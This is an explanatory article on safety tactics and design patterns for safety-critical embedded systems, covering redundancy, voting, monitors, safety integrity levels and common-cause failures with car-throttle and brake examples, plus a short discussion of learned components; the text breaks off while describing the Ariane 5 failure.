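# Safety tactics and design patterns for safety-critical embedded systems, and how far they apply to learned components

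## What is a safety-critical real-time system, and what are its safety tactics and design patterns?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples are brakes, flight controls, railway signals and infusion pumps. Nearly all of them now contain an embedded system, which is hardware and software inside a larger product that reads sensors and drives actuators, such as motors and valves, to do one dedicated job. Many are also real-time systems, which *Design Patterns for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Armoush, 2010) defines as systems whose correctness depends on when a result arrives as well as on the result itself.

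Engineers usually build the protective parts of a safety-critical real-time system from known solutions, such as a timer that resets a frozen program or a vote among three computers. A safety tactic is a single design decision of this kind. A design pattern is a reusable arrangement of components that combines tactics to solve a recurring problem, and its description includes its drawbacks.

In a petrol car with an electronic throttle, for example, no cable connects the accelerator pedal to the engine. Two sensors measure the pedal's position, a computer works out how far the throttle plate (the flap that lets air into the engine) should open, and a small motor turns the plate against a spring. Further sensors measure the plate's position. If the motor loses its current, the spring nearly closes the plate, and the car can only creep. A fully electronic brake has the same chain of sensor,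 computer and actuator, but a spring cannot make it safe, because it is dangerous for the brakes either to release or to lock at speed.

### Faults, errors and failures

In safety engineering, a fault is a cause, an error is the wrong internal state it produces, and a failure is wrong service at the output. Suppose a stray particle flips a bit in the throttle computer's memory. The flipped bit is the fault. If it belongs to the number that stores the requested throttle opening, that number is now wrong, which is an error. If the computer then opens the throttle fully while the driver's foot is off the pedal, the throttle has failed. The sequence can stop before a failure if the program overwrites the bad number before using it or if a check catches it.

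Whether a problem is called a fault or a failure depends on the level of the system being described. ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard (*Road vehicles — Functional safety*, 2018), treats the failure of a component as a fault in the larger function that contains it. When a pedal sensor stops working, the sensor has failed, and the throttle control has a fault that its design may or may not tolerate. Different faults can also cause the same vehicle failure. For example, a car may buck as it starts to cross an intersection because of a software mistake, a hardware design mistake or a broken part.

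A random fault is a hardware fault that occurs by chance, such as a flipped bit or a worn contact. A systematic fault is a mistake in specification, design or code, and it recurs whenever its triggering conditions recur. For example, a programmer might store the speed of pedal travel in a variable that is too small for it, so that a very fast press on the pedal makes the value wrap round to a negative number. Every car of that model has the fault from the day of sale, but it shows only when someone presses the pedal that fast. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, an entry in the drilling industry's glossary, similarly describes software bugs as existing faults that turn into failures when the input data activate them.

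Engineers can estimate the rate of random hardware faults from parts in service. A spare computer protects against these faults because two chips rarely break in the same hour, but it doesn't protect against a software bug if it runs a copy of the same program. In *Robustness*, a report from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, Kazman, Bianco and colleagues (2021) therefore recommend identical copies against random hardware failures and warn that the copies give no protection against design or implementation errors.

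Some wrong outputs come from neither source. A camera system may work exactly as built and still miss a pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk. Engineers call this a performance insufficiency, and the scope of ISO 26262 explicitly excludes a system's nominal performance.

### Hazards and safe states

A hazard is a situation that poses actual or potential danger to people or the environment. For the throttle, the obvious hazard is unintended acceleration. Whether it leads to an accident depends on whether anyone is in the way and whether the driver can still brake.

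A safe state is a condition in which the hazard is absent or the risk is acceptably low. For unintended acceleration, the safe state is a nearly closed throttle plate. The throttle is fail-safe because the spring returns the plate to that position when the electronics fail. Even this state has limits, since a car can stall on a level crossing. An aircraft in the air usually has no safe state, as Armoush points out, so its controls must keep working correctly. Such a system must be fail-operational, meaning that it can keep delivering a necessary function after a fault, possibly in reduced form. The electronic brake must also be fail-operational.

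Safety is easy to confuse with two neighbouring qualities. Reliability is the probability that a system performs its required function for a stated time, and availability is its readiness to perform the function when someone needs it. They can conflict with safety. Take a throttle controller that cuts the motor current whenever a reading looks odd, and suppose, with invented figures, that it does so needlessly once in 100 hours of driving and that each stop costs two hours in a workshop. At a constant rate of λ failures per hour, reliability over *t* hours is

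R(t) = e^(−λt)

so the car completes a one-hour trip with probability e^(−0.01), about 99%. Its availability is 100/(100 + 2), about 98%. Its rate of unintended acceleration may be practically nil, and still few people would keep a car that gives up on one trip in a hundred. With the current off for good, the throttle would be perfectly safe and the car useless.

IEC 61508, the general industrial safety standard, uses the term "safe failure" for a failure that causes a needless stop or makes one more likely. In the definition reproduced by Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, such a failure triggers the safety function spuriously and puts the equipment into its safe state, or raises the probability of this happening.

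How often that happens depends partly on where the designer sets the limits. In an example from ISO, a system compares two temperature sensors, treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault and goes to its safe state. A limit of 1 °C would catch smaller drifts but cause more unnecessary stops. Neither limit catches two sensors that drift together. If a shared cause, such as a bad supply voltage, makes both drift, this is a common-cause failure.

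An airbag is dangerous if it fires when there is no crash or fails to fire in one. ISO sketches a design with two independent accelerometers and two independent firing circuits, in which the airbag fires only if both circuits close. If each circuit closes wrongly with probability *p*, both do so with probability *p*², which makes unwanted firing much rarer than with a single circuit. But if each circuit fails to close in a crash with probability *q*, the airbag fails to fire with probability of about 2*q*, roughly twice that of a single circuit.

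### Deadlines and the time a fault may last

A hard deadline is a time limit whose violation counts as a failure, even if the late result is correct. The throttle program reads its sensors, calculates and drives the motor in a fixed cycle, say every 5 milliseconds, and each cycle must finish before the next one starts. To guarantee this, engineers need the worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long a piece of code can take on given hardware. The average time is not enough, because a routine that usually takes 1 millisecond, but 7 when its data are in slow memory, will eventually miss the deadline.

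The fault-tolerant time interval is the longest time a fault may persist before it can lead to a hazardous event. It depends on the physics of the vehicle and its surroundings. Suppose a throttle that opens by itself becomes dangerous after 200 milliseconds, and the spring takes 120 milliseconds to close it once the current is cut. If the program waits for three bad readings in a row before cutting the current, detection takes 15 milliseconds and the whole reaction takes 135. Waiting for ten bad readings makes the controller more available because there are fewer false alarms, but the reaction then takes 170 milliseconds. Waiting for twenty makes it 220, which is too long.

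Glossaries sometimes use this term loosely. *The Top 35 ISO 26262 acronyms and abbreviations*, from the chip-technology firm Arteris, describes the interval as running from the fault to the point where the system can go to a safe state. The interval is the time the system has to respond, not the time it takes.

Kazman and colleagues include such limits in their example requirements. In one, when the software that manages an aircraft's radar altimeter fails to deliver its data by the deadline, the flight management system must detect the failure within 2 milliseconds, switch to a backup within 5 and restart the faulty software within 10.

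### Safety integrity levels and diagnostic coverage

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade that sets how rigorously engineers must build a function and how rarely it may fail dangerously. IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), defines four levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. ISO 26262 adapts that standard for road vehicles. Its automotive levels, ASIL A to ASIL D, depend on the severity of the possible harm, the exposure to the situation and the chance that the people involved can control it.

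For functions that work continuously, as a throttle does, the targets at the two ends of each scale are as follows.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 (highest) | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years of operation |
| SIL 1 (lowest) | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years of operation |
| ASIL D (highest) | below 10⁻⁸ | more than 11,000 years of operation |
| ASIL A (lowest) | no numerical target | – |

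Small differences in these rates matter across a fleet. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, accumulate a million hours daily. At 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, the fleet would have ten a day, and at 10⁻⁸ about four a year. For functions needed once a year or less, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, IEC 61508 counts failures per demand instead. The sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs gives the limits as one dangerous failure in 10 demands for SIL 1 and one in 10,000 for SIL 4.

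A failure-rate target covers the whole chain from sensor to actuator. Schneider Electric's guide to the average frequency of dangerous failure has users add the failure rates of the parts. For example, a pedal sensor at 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, a computer at 5 × 10⁻⁹ and a motor drive at 2 × 10⁻⁹ would total 9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which just meets the ASIL D target.

The target failure rates apply only to random hardware failures, as the software company itemis explains in its glossary. IEC concedes that nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failures. It therefore prescribes stricter methods of specification, design and testing at each higher level, and lets the manufacturer claim the target rate for the function if the work meets all the requirements. When a supplier claims 10⁻⁸ for a controller that contains a lot of software, the claim rests on failure data for the hardware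 and on the belief that a strict process leaves few bugs in the software. IEC says it bases these requirements on industrial experience and judgement. The automotive levels put even more emphasis on systematic failures. According to ISO, an ASIL is primarily concerned with systematic safety, and the hardware targets are an additional requirement.

Part of any hardware calculation is diagnostic coverage, the fraction of dangerous faults, weighted by their rate, that built-in checks detect. Reliability engineers split the rate of dangerous failures into a detected part λ_DD and an undetected part λ_DU, two quantities that PR electronics, a maker of signal converters, lists beside coverage on its reference poster. Then

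DC = λ_DD / (λ_DD + λ_DU)

If the throttle computer has dangerous faults at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, checks with 90% coverage leave 10⁻⁷ per hour undetected, and checks with 99% coverage leave 10⁻⁸. IEC 61508 classifies coverage as low from 60%, medium from 90% and high from 99%. The coverage figure is meaningful only if the system reacts to a detected fault within the fault-tolerant time interval and the analysts' list of possible faults was reasonably complete.

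### Tactics and patterns

Kazman and colleagues compare tactics to atoms and patterns to molecules. An example is triple modular redundancy, one of the oldest patterns, which goes back at least to the magnetic drum memories of 1951. Three components do the same job on the same inputs, and a voter passes on the majority answer. In the throttle, three computers would each calculate the opening.

This pattern combines two tactics, active redundancy and voting. In active redundancy, several components process the same inputs in parallel, so each stays synchronized with the others and can take over within milliseconds. Redundancy alone provides spares but no way to tell when to use them. Voting compares the outputs, reports any disagreement and selects a value. The pattern uses three computers so that the throttle can keep operating when one disagrees with the other two. With only two, the system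 could still detect a disagreement but couldn't tell which answer was wrong, so the throttle could only go to its safe state.

The same exercise works on patterns without redundancy. A software circuit breaker wraps a service and stops passing requests to it once the service misbehaves. It consists of a monitor, which watches the service, and a timeout, which raises an alarm when a response is overdue.

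A pattern, unlike a tactic, describes the problem it solves and the drawbacks of using it. The idea comes from the architect Christopher Alexander, who documented recurring building designs by their context, problem and solution. Armoush found that the usual pattern descriptions omitted what matters most in safety work, and added entries for a pattern's effect on reliability, safety, cost, ease of modification and execution time. Triple modular redundancy, for example, requires three sets of hardware, more energy and a voter that hardly ever fails.

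The tactics that Kazman and colleagues list are meant to improve robustness, the ability to keep working, which can be the wrong aim for a fail-safe system. Only a few, such as aborting an operation before it does damage, are primarily about safety. Most of the tactics also address only anticipated faults. Kazman and colleagues name a handful that help with unanticipated ones, including rollback to an earlier good state and return to a safe state.

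### Where a neural network comes in

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of its input numbers *x*, applies a simple nonlinear function *f*, and passes the result *y* to the next layer. This can be written as *y* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*), where *W* and *b* hold the layer's weights. A training program sets the weights by running the network on examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and repeatedly adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Engineers then usually freeze the weights and load them into the product like any other data. Such a learned component can be used in a throttle or brake control system in several ways. Often it finds cars and pedestrians in a camera image so that the controller can brake for them. It may also replace a sensor by estimating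 brake pressure or engine torque from signals that are cheaper to measure. More rarely, it calculates the throttle or brake command itself, in place of a control law written by an engineer.

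## What is in the catalogues, and how does a designer choose from them?

The best-known catalogues of safety tactics and patterns appeared between 2002 and 2013. They overlap a great deal because they mostly record designs that engineers already used.

### The main catalogues

The textbook *Software Architecture in Practice*, by Bass, Clements and Kazman, popularised tactics as a way to design for qualities such as availability and performance. In *Safety Tactics for Software Architecture Design* (2004), Weihang Wu and Tim Kelly extended the idea to safety and sorted the tactics into three groups:

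- Failure avoidance aims to keep failures from arising at all. For example, a designer can keep the throttle computer simple by leaving the car's music player to another computer.
- Failure detection includes timeouts, sanity checks and comparisons, such as a comparison of the two pedal sensors.
- Failure containment limits the effect of a failure through redundancy, voting, recovery or a barrier between components.

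The fourth edition of the textbook (2021) has a safety chapter with much the same groups. The Software Engineering Institute's robustness tactics include many of the same techniques.

Armoush calls Bruce Powel Douglass's work the most popular of the pattern catalogues in the safety field. Douglass's *Real-Time Design Patterns* (2002) covers concurrency, resource sharing and distribution as well as safe and reliable architectures. The book has influenced later catalogues. Armoush's, for example, cites Douglass for six of its eight hardware patterns, either for the pattern itself or for another name for it.

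Armoush collected fourteen established techniques from the literature and added one of his own. Eight of the fifteen patterns concern hardware, five concern software, and two combine both. He put them into a desktop program that helps designers choose among them.

*Security Analysis of Safety Patterns* (Preschern, Kajtazovic and Kreiner, 2013) builds on a pattern system that the three researchers had published the same year. The pattern system presents each pattern as a change to the same unprotected, single-channel system, and links the patterns to tactics and safety arguments. A safety argument is a structured explanation of how the evidence supports a claim, such as "the throttle cannot open by itself".

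Jari Rauhamäki and colleagues wrote patterns for machine and plant control from 2012 onwards. Some concern undesired interference, for example between a machine's ordinary control program and its safety functions.

### The fifteen patterns

The table lists Armoush's patterns. A "version" is one of several programs that separate teams write independently from the same specification. An acceptance test checks whether a result is reasonable. A transient fault, such as a brief disturbance on a wire, disappears by itself.

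| Pattern | Tactics it combines | Faults it covers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous Duplex | Identical spare, fault detection, switch-over | Random hardware faults | Two sets of hardware |
| Heterogeneous Duplex | Different spare, fault detection, switch-over | Random and systematic faults | Two sets of hardware and two separate developments |
| Triple Modular Redundancy | Three identical channels, voting | Random hardware faults | Three sets of hardware |
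| M-out-of-N | N identical channels, voting | Random hardware faults | N sets of hardware |
| Monitor-Actuator | Comparison of command and effect, shutdown | Faults in the main channel that show at the actuator | Extra sensors and a second, simpler channel |
| Sanity Check | Rough comparison, shutdown | Faults that cause a large deviation | Cheap sensors and a very simple channel |
| Watchdog | Timeout, sequence check, reset or shutdown | Late or out-of-order steps | A timer with its own clock |
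| Safety Executive | Timeout, coordinated shutdown or switch to a backup | Faults that a watchdog can detect, where shutdown takes many steps | Three different subsystems |
| N-Version Programming | Diverse versions, voting | Software faults | N versions and N processors |
| Recovery Block | Diverse versions, acceptance test, rollback | Software faults | N versions and a good test |
| Acceptance Voting | Diverse versions, acceptance test, voting | Software faults | N versions, N processors and a test |
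| N-Self Checking Programming | Diverse versions, each with its own test | Software faults | N versions and N tests |
| Recovery Block with Backup Voting | Recovery block, then a vote on the rejected results | Software faults, where the test is weak | N versions, and slightly less safety than a plain recovery block |
| Protected Single Channel | Data checks, optional monitoring of the actuator | Transient faults | Checking code, sometimes extra sensors |
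| 3-Level Safety Monitoring | Comparison, sequence check, watchdog | Faults in the control program, timing faults | A watchdog, extra sensors and processor time |

Identical channels raise the cost of every car built, but the engineers develop the design only once. Diverse versions are expensive mainly to develop. Armoush cites an estimate that each additional version costs 75 to 80% as much as a single one, so three versions would cost about two and a half times as much as one.

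### How the catalogue describes and rates a pattern

Every entry in Armoush's catalogue follows the same template. It starts with the pattern's name, type, context, problem and structure. It then covers the five qualities that he found missing from other pattern descriptions, and ends with advice on implementation, side effects and related patterns.

The Monitor-Actuator pattern illustrates the fields. It uses a second channel to compare what the actuator does with what it should do. Its context is a system that has a safe state and doesn't need high availability, such as the throttle but not an aircraft's flight controls. Its cost is moderate because the second channel is simpler than the first. Modification takes some extra work, since a designer who adds a function to the main channel must also extend the monitor. Execution time does not change because the two channels run in parallel.

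For reliability and safety, Armoush wanted numbers. A pattern has no failure rate of its own until someone builds it, so he compares it with an unprotected single channel. If R_old is the reliability of that channel and R_new the reliability with the pattern, the relative reliability improvement is

RRI = (R_new − R_old) / (1 − R_old)

This is the share of the possible improvement that the pattern achieves. The relative safety improvement does the same for the probability of an unsafe failure, P:

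RSI = 1 − P_new / P_old

He assumes the worst case, that every failure of the unprotected channel is unsafe. Suppose a fleet of cars without monitors would have 100 such throttle failures. If the monitor itself works 99% of the time and recognises 90% of the failures, it catches 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89%, of them. About 11 unsafe failures remain, so the relative safety improvement is 89%. The relative reliability improvement is zero, because the car still loses its throttle each time. In practice it would be slightly negative, because monitors also raise false alarms, which the formula for this pattern leaves out.

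The safety field also contains a grade for each safety integrity level (SIL). To work out the grade, Armoush splits a pattern into techniques that IEC 61508 grades, and gives 3 points for "highly recommended", 2 for "recommended", 1 for no recommendation and 0 for "not recommended". He averages the points and converts the average back into a grade. At SIL 3, for example, triple modular redundancy combines a "recommended" technique with a "highly recommended" one, so its average is 2.5, for which he introduced the grade "moderately recommended".

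These grades are a poor guide to choosing a pattern. Because they are averages, adding a technique lowers a pattern's score whenever the standard grades that technique lower than the others. The Heterogeneous Duplex pattern is a Homogeneous Duplex with diverse hardware, and it covers systematic faults as well as random ones, but its average at SIL 3 is lower, 2.33 against 2.5. The Watchdog gets the top grade at every level because it uses a single, highly recommended technique, although according to the same entry designers rarely use it alone in safety-critical systems. The catalogue also misgrades the Safety Executive at SIL 3, giving it plain "recommended" when its four techniques average 2.5.

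### Choosing a pattern for the throttle

The decision trees are the more useful part of the catalogue. Armoush defines one general design problem and six specific ones: transient faults, random hardware faults, systematic hardware faults, safety monitoring, timing faults and software faults. Each has its own tree. The branches are questions about what the system needs and what the project can afford, and the leaves are 33 solutions, some of which combine several patterns.

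The tree for safety monitoring suits the throttle. It has four questions.

1. Does the system need direct safety monitoring? If not, the tree recommends a Watchdog.
2. Can it have more than one hardware channel? If not, the answer is 3-Level Safety Monitoring.
3. Does it need central monitoring and complex safety measures? If so, the answer is a Safety Executive.
4. How much safety coverage does it need? For high coverage the answer is a Monitor-Actuator, and for medium coverage a Sanity Check.

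The throttle needs direct monitoring, because a watchdog would not detect a program that calculates the wrong opening on time every 5 milliseconds. The second question is about cost. If the manufacturer will not pay for a second computer, the tree ends at 3-Level Safety Monitoring, which combines an external watchdog with one computer that runs the control program, a program that monitors it and a set of self-tests. This answer is realistic, since according to Armoush the German car supplier Bosch proposed the same design, under the name E-Gas, to control the drive power of motor vehicles.

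If the manufacturer does pay for a second channel, the third question is easy to answer, because a single action, cutting the motor current, makes the throttle safe. The answer to the fourth then determines whether to use a Sanity Check or a Monitor-Actuator. A Sanity Check would detect a throttle that opens fully when the driver requests a quarter, but perhaps not one that opens to a third. That smaller error could matter for unintended acceleration at low speed in a car park, which favours the Monitor-Actuator.

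A designer who followed the grades would make the opposite choice, because 3-Level Safety Monitoring is "highly recommended" at SIL 3 and the Monitor-Actuator is only "recommended". But Armoush himself writes that 3-Level Safety Monitoring detects fewer faults, because the monitor runs on the hardware it is supposed to check.

Patterns that just shut the system down are unsuitable for the electronic brake. The Safety Executive is the only solution in this tree that can hand over to a backup channel. Otherwise, the designer has to look in the trees for hardware faults, which contain the duplex and voting patterns.

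A designer who can't answer a question may choose "don't care". The program then follows every branch from that point and compares the solutions it reaches. For the throttle, answering "don't care" to the questions about the second channel and coverage would leave 3-Level Safety Monitoring, the Monitor-Actuator and the Sanity Check as candidates. Armoush cautions that the program finds the best match to the answers given, which may not be the best solution. No question in this tree covers how often each kind of fault occurs or how much time the system has to react, so the engineer still has to check the result against the fault-tolerant time interval.

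### Security, arguments and automatic selection

The early catalogues dealt with faults that occur by chance or by mistake. An attacker can cause the same errors on purpose, and in two channels at once. Preschern and colleagues therefore checked their safety patterns against STRIDE, Microsoft's list of six kinds of threat. They dropped two, repudiation (denying an action) and disclosure of information, because neither directly affects safety functions. They then asked what happens if an attacker alters or blocks the data on each connection in a pattern, or impersonates or gains control of each processing element.

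They then sorted the threats by whether the attack endangers the safety function, forces the system into its safe state, or leaves it working. All six threats they found in the unprotected basic system are safety-critical. But the result of an attack depends on the system's safe state. If someone blocks the pedal signal, a well-designed throttle closes and the car is merely stuck, but the same attack on an electronic brake endangers the driver.

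The worked example applies the Heterogeneous Duplex pattern to a substation device that cuts off part of the electrical network when the voltage is too high. Two processors run different programs on separate sets of sensor data, and each regularly sends the results of a self-test to a third chip. If the main processor fails its test, the third chip switches to the backup. Using two different programs protects well against a bug in either one. However, both processors accept software updates over the substation's local network, so an attacker who can install a false update could take over both. Both also depend on a unit that distributes the sensor readings over Ethernet.

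Preschern and colleagues add an integrity check for updates and move the sensor unit to a separate network. Some threats need no measure. For example, an attacker can't block the messages to the third chip from outside, because they travel over fixed wires inside the device. Preschern and colleagues keep such threats in the argument, with the reason for dismissing them, so that an engineer who later changes the wiring can see what depended on it. The example is a reasoned argument on paper and doesn't measure how well the device would resist an attack.

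There are also patterns for arguments of this kind. Gleirscher and Kugele (2019) surveyed both design patterns and argument patterns in *Assurance of System Safety*. An argument pattern is a reusable outline for defending a claim, such as "system S is free of hazard H" or "the development process complies with standard X". One online catalogue they cite contains 45 argument patterns. If an engineer follows a design pattern and adds a monitor to the throttle, an argument pattern lists what the engineer must then show, for instance that the monitor reacts in time.

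Other researchers have tried to automate the choice of pattern. Armoush's program relies on the designer's answers, whereas some of the later tools that Gleirscher and Kugele describe work on a model of the system. Delmas and colleagues (2015 and 2017) start from an architecture and a set of safety requirements. Their tool treats possible additions, such as a redundant component, as variables and uses a solver (a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions) to look for the best combination. Given a library of safety mechanisms and a requirement, the method of Trindade and colleagues (2014) automatically inserts a suitable mechanism into existing software.

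Tools like these can compare far more combinations than a person could, and they check each one against every requirement. But they can't account for faults missing from the fault model. If the model of the throttle contains no fault that makes both pedal sensors drift together, the solver won't require two different kinds of sensor.

### How strong is the evidence, and does it extend to machine learning?

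Most of the evidence for the patterns in the catalogues is that engineers have used them many times. Armoush describes his patterns as well-known and proven methods from the literature. Repeated use is good evidence that a pattern can be built and that its drawbacks are known. It is much weaker evidence of how many accidents the pattern prevents, or of whether a cheaper one would have done as well.

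The rest comes from models. Besides his formulas, Armoush simulated four of the software patterns. The simulator randomly marked each of a million possible inputs as handled correctly or wrongly by each of three program versions, with error rates of up to 10%. With a single acceptance test, the Recovery Block and Acceptance Voting patterns improved reliability only if the test was wrong less often than the versions it checked. Otherwise the test became the weakest part, because it checked every version and could reject correct results from all of them. Acceptance Voting still gave the largest improvement in safety in every case.

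The simulation is useful for finding such weak points, but its percentages depend on the assumptions. The formulas for the software patterns assume that versions fail independently and equally often. The simulator can also make versions fail together, but someone has to choose the rate, and only data from real programs could establish the correct one.

Few comparisons come from systems in use. Gleirscher and Kugele conclude that research is lacking on how patterns improve claims about a system's safety. This gap is surprising in such an old discipline, but perhaps understandable, since dangerous failures are rare and manufacturers don't build half their cars with a monitor and half without to compare them.

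None of the catalogues described here has a pattern designed for a learned component. Armoush's six specific problems all concern broken hardware, disturbances, late steps or mistakes in design and code. His software formulas define a version's failure as the result of a bug in its implementation, so they leave out performance insufficiencies.

The wider literature has the same emphasis. Gleirscher and Kugele group a selection of studies by type of risk, with 20 under general technical defects, mainly random hardware faults, and only 4 under defects of specification and design. Another 8 deal with hazardous behaviour and accidents, the category nearest to a performance insufficiency. Gleirscher and Kugele also give an example close to this problem, a mobile robot that kills someone, although no component has failed, because it cannot stop early for moving obstacles.

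Some of the existing patterns may still work for such a robot, or for a car with a neural network in its brake control. Monitor-Actuator and Sanity Check test only the command and its effect, so they can be applied in the same way whether the controller was programmed or trained. However, the monitor needs an independent way to determine the correct effect. A throttle monitor can easily get this from the pedal sensors, but a monitor for a camera system that detects pedestrians would need another way to detect them.

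## How do redundancy and voting mask faults, and when do they fail?

An electronic brake must keep working when one of its computers breaks, so it needs more than one channel (a complete path from input through computation to output). A redundant system masks a fault if its output stays correct while one of its channels is wrong. It can do this with two channels and a switch, or with three or more channels and a vote.

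### Two channels and a switch

In the Homogeneous Duplex pattern, two identical channels each have their own sensors, computer and output stage.

1. Both channels read the pedal and calculate a braking force.
2. A switch connects the primary channel to the brakes.
3. A fault detector compares the two results and does nothing while they agree.
4. If they differ, the detector works out which channel is faulty.
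5. If the primary channel is faulty, the switch connects the secondary one instead.

The fourth step is the hard one because a disagreement doesn't show which channel is wrong. Armoush lists two ways to find out. An acceptance test checks whether each channel's inputs and outputs are plausible, for example whether the calculated force is one the brakes can produce. A hardware test exercises the circuits of both channels, but it is only efficient for permanent faults, since a brief disturbance has usually passed before the test runs. A designer can also use the acceptance test to identify a possibly faulty channel and the hardware test to confirm the fault.

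The speed of the handover depends on the spare's state before the fault. A hot spare runs continuously in parallel with the primary channel, a warm spare idles, and a cold spare is off until needed. A cold spare saves power, but its startup delay is too long for a brake computer in a car at motorway speed. Even a hot spare may lose one step of the calculation during the switch.

Armoush's reliability formula contains a coverage factor *C*, the probability that the detector identifies the faulty channel. Let R_r be the probability that a channel has no random fault during a trip, and R_s the probability that no systematic fault shows itself. With a perfect detector circuit and switch, the reliability of the pair is

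R = [R_r² + 2C·R_r(1 − R_r)]·R_s

The first term in the brackets covers trips on which neither channel has a random fault. The second covers trips on which exactly one does and the detector picks the right channel. R_s appears only once because both channels have the same design, so a systematic fault stops both.

In the Heterogeneous Duplex pattern, separate teams design the two channels, preferably with different hardware and algorithms. Each channel then has its own systematic faults. If *r* = R_r·R_s is the reliability of one channel, the formula becomes

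R = r² + 2C·r(1 − r)

Suppose that on each trip a channel has a 1% chance of a random failure and a 1% chance of a systematic one, and that the detector is right 90% of the time. A single channel then fails on about 2% of trips, the identical pair on 1.2% and the diverse pair on 0.4%. Most of the identical pair's remaining failures are systematic.

In both formulas, the result depends heavily on the detector. The diverse pair is no better than a single channel when *C* drops to 0.5, because the detector then does no better than a coin toss. Below 0.5, the pair is worse. The second formula assumes that the two designs fail independently, which is much less certain for design mistakes than for worn parts.

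### Either channel or both?

Two channels can also work without a detector that identifies the faulty one, if the system has a safe state. Suppose two throttle computers monitor for unintended acceleration, and each can send a signal to cut the motor current. A 1-out-of-2 arrangement cuts the current when either computer sends the signal, while a 2-out-of-2 arrangement requires signals from both.

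The results below are for computers that fail independently, each missing a necessary stop with probability *d* and asking for a needless one with probability *s*.

| Arrangement | Misses a necessary stop | Stops needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| One computer | d | s |
| 1-out-of-2 | d² | about 2s |
| 2-out-of-2 | about 2d | s² |
| 2-out-of-3 | about 3d² | about 3s² |

If *d* and *s* are both 0.001, the 1-out-of-2 throttle misses one necessary stop in a million but stops needlessly twice in a thousand. It is safer than the 2-out-of-2 throttle but less available. With a third computer and a majority vote, the rates of missed and needless stops are both about three in a million.

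M-out-of-N names are easy to reverse. In shutdown systems, M is the number of votes needed to stop, whereas Armoush uses it for the number of channels that must agree before the system delivers an output. If two throttle computers must agree before the motor gets any current, the arrangement is 2-out-of-2 in his catalogue, but a shutdown engineer would call it 1-out-of-2 because either computer can stop the motor.

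### Three channels and a vote

Triple modular redundancy replaces the switch with a majority vote among three identical channels. The system doesn't need to find out why one channel disagrees, and it loses no data in a switch-over.

Suppose each channel works with probability *r*, the channels fail independently, and the voter is perfect. All three channels work with probability r³. Exactly two work with probability 3r²(1 − r), because any of the three may be the broken one. Either case is good enough, so

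R = r³ + 3r²(1 − r) = 3r² − 2r³

For r = 0.9, this gives 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972, so the vote cuts the failure probability from 10% to 2.8%. For r = 0.4, it gives 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352, which is worse than one channel alone. The difference between the triple system and a single channel is

R − r = r(1 − r)(2r − 1)

which is negative whenever *r* is below 0.5. If the channels are wrong more often than right, the majority usually is too.

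Even a channel that rarely fails becomes less reliable over a longer mission. At a constant failure rate λ without repairs, a channel's reliability drops to 0.5 after 0.69/λ hours, or 69% of its mean time to failure. From then on, the triple system is less likely to be working than a single channel. Its mean time to failure is 5/(6λ), shorter than the single channel's 1/λ. Triple redundancy therefore suits short missions, or systems such as cars and aircraft in which mechanics can replace a broken channel before a second one fails.

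A real voter also fails sometimes, so the formula's result must be multiplied by the voter's reliability. If each channel works with probability 0.999, the channels cause about three system failures in a million trips. A voter that fails once in 10,000 trips would cause about a hundred failures in the same million. Armoush therefore recommends a very simple voter, or three of them.

If all three channels share one pedal sensor, a single sensor fault gives them all the same wrong input. Three separate sensors avoid this, but their readings never match exactly, and some respond faster than others. The voter then has to treat two outputs *A* and *B* as equal if |A − B| < δ. Here again there is a trade-off, because a larger tolerance δ reduces false alarms but lets more drift go undetected.

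The M-out-of-N pattern generalises the vote to *N* channels, of which *M* must agree. In Armoush's sense of the term, its reliability is

R = Σ (from i = M to N) (N choose i)·rⁱ(1 − r)^(N−i)

Each term is the probability that exactly *i* channels work. Swapping *r* and 1 − *r* gives the probability of a wrong output, assuming the worst case that all faulty channels give the same wrong answer. For *r* = 0.9, 2-out-of-3 voting delivers a correct output with probability 0.972 and a wrong one with probability 0.028. For 3-out-of-3, these probabilities fall to 0.729 and 0.001. In the remaining 27% of cases, the channels disagree and the system delivers no output. Requiring all channels to agree is therefore the safest policy for a throttle, which can close when they disagree, but is no use for a brake.

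### Failures with a shared cause

The formulas above multiply probabilities, which is correct only if the channels fail independently. But three brake computers may share a power supply, a hot engine bay or a bad batch of chips. The beta-factor model is a simple way to include such common causes, and it assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures comes from causes that make all the channels fail at once.

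If a channel fails with probability *q*, a 2-out-of-3 system then fails with probability of about

3[(1 − β)q]² + βq

For q = 0.001 and β = 5%, the independent term is about 3 × 10⁻⁶ and the shared term is 5 × 10⁻⁵, so shared causes account for about 95% of the system's failures. Voting still makes the system about 19 times less likely to fail than one channel, but the independent formula predicts a factor of more than 300.

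Adding more channels hardly helps, because the shared term doesn't depend on their number. A designer has to reduce β itself, for example by giving each computer its own power supply and mounting the computers in different parts of the car. The two terms are equal only when β is about 0.3%, and few manufacturers have enough failure data to show that their β is that low. They usually estimate it with a checklist of design measures such as separate power supplies.

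For a systematic fault in identical channels, β is practically 100%. The standard example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996. The rocket had two inertial reference units to measure its attitude and movement. They had identical hardware and software, and one was a hot spare for the other, as in a Homogeneous Duplex.

About 37 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, both units shut down. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) attributes the shutdown to a routine that converted a 64-bit number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, on which the number had always fitted. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, so the number became too large and the conversion failed.

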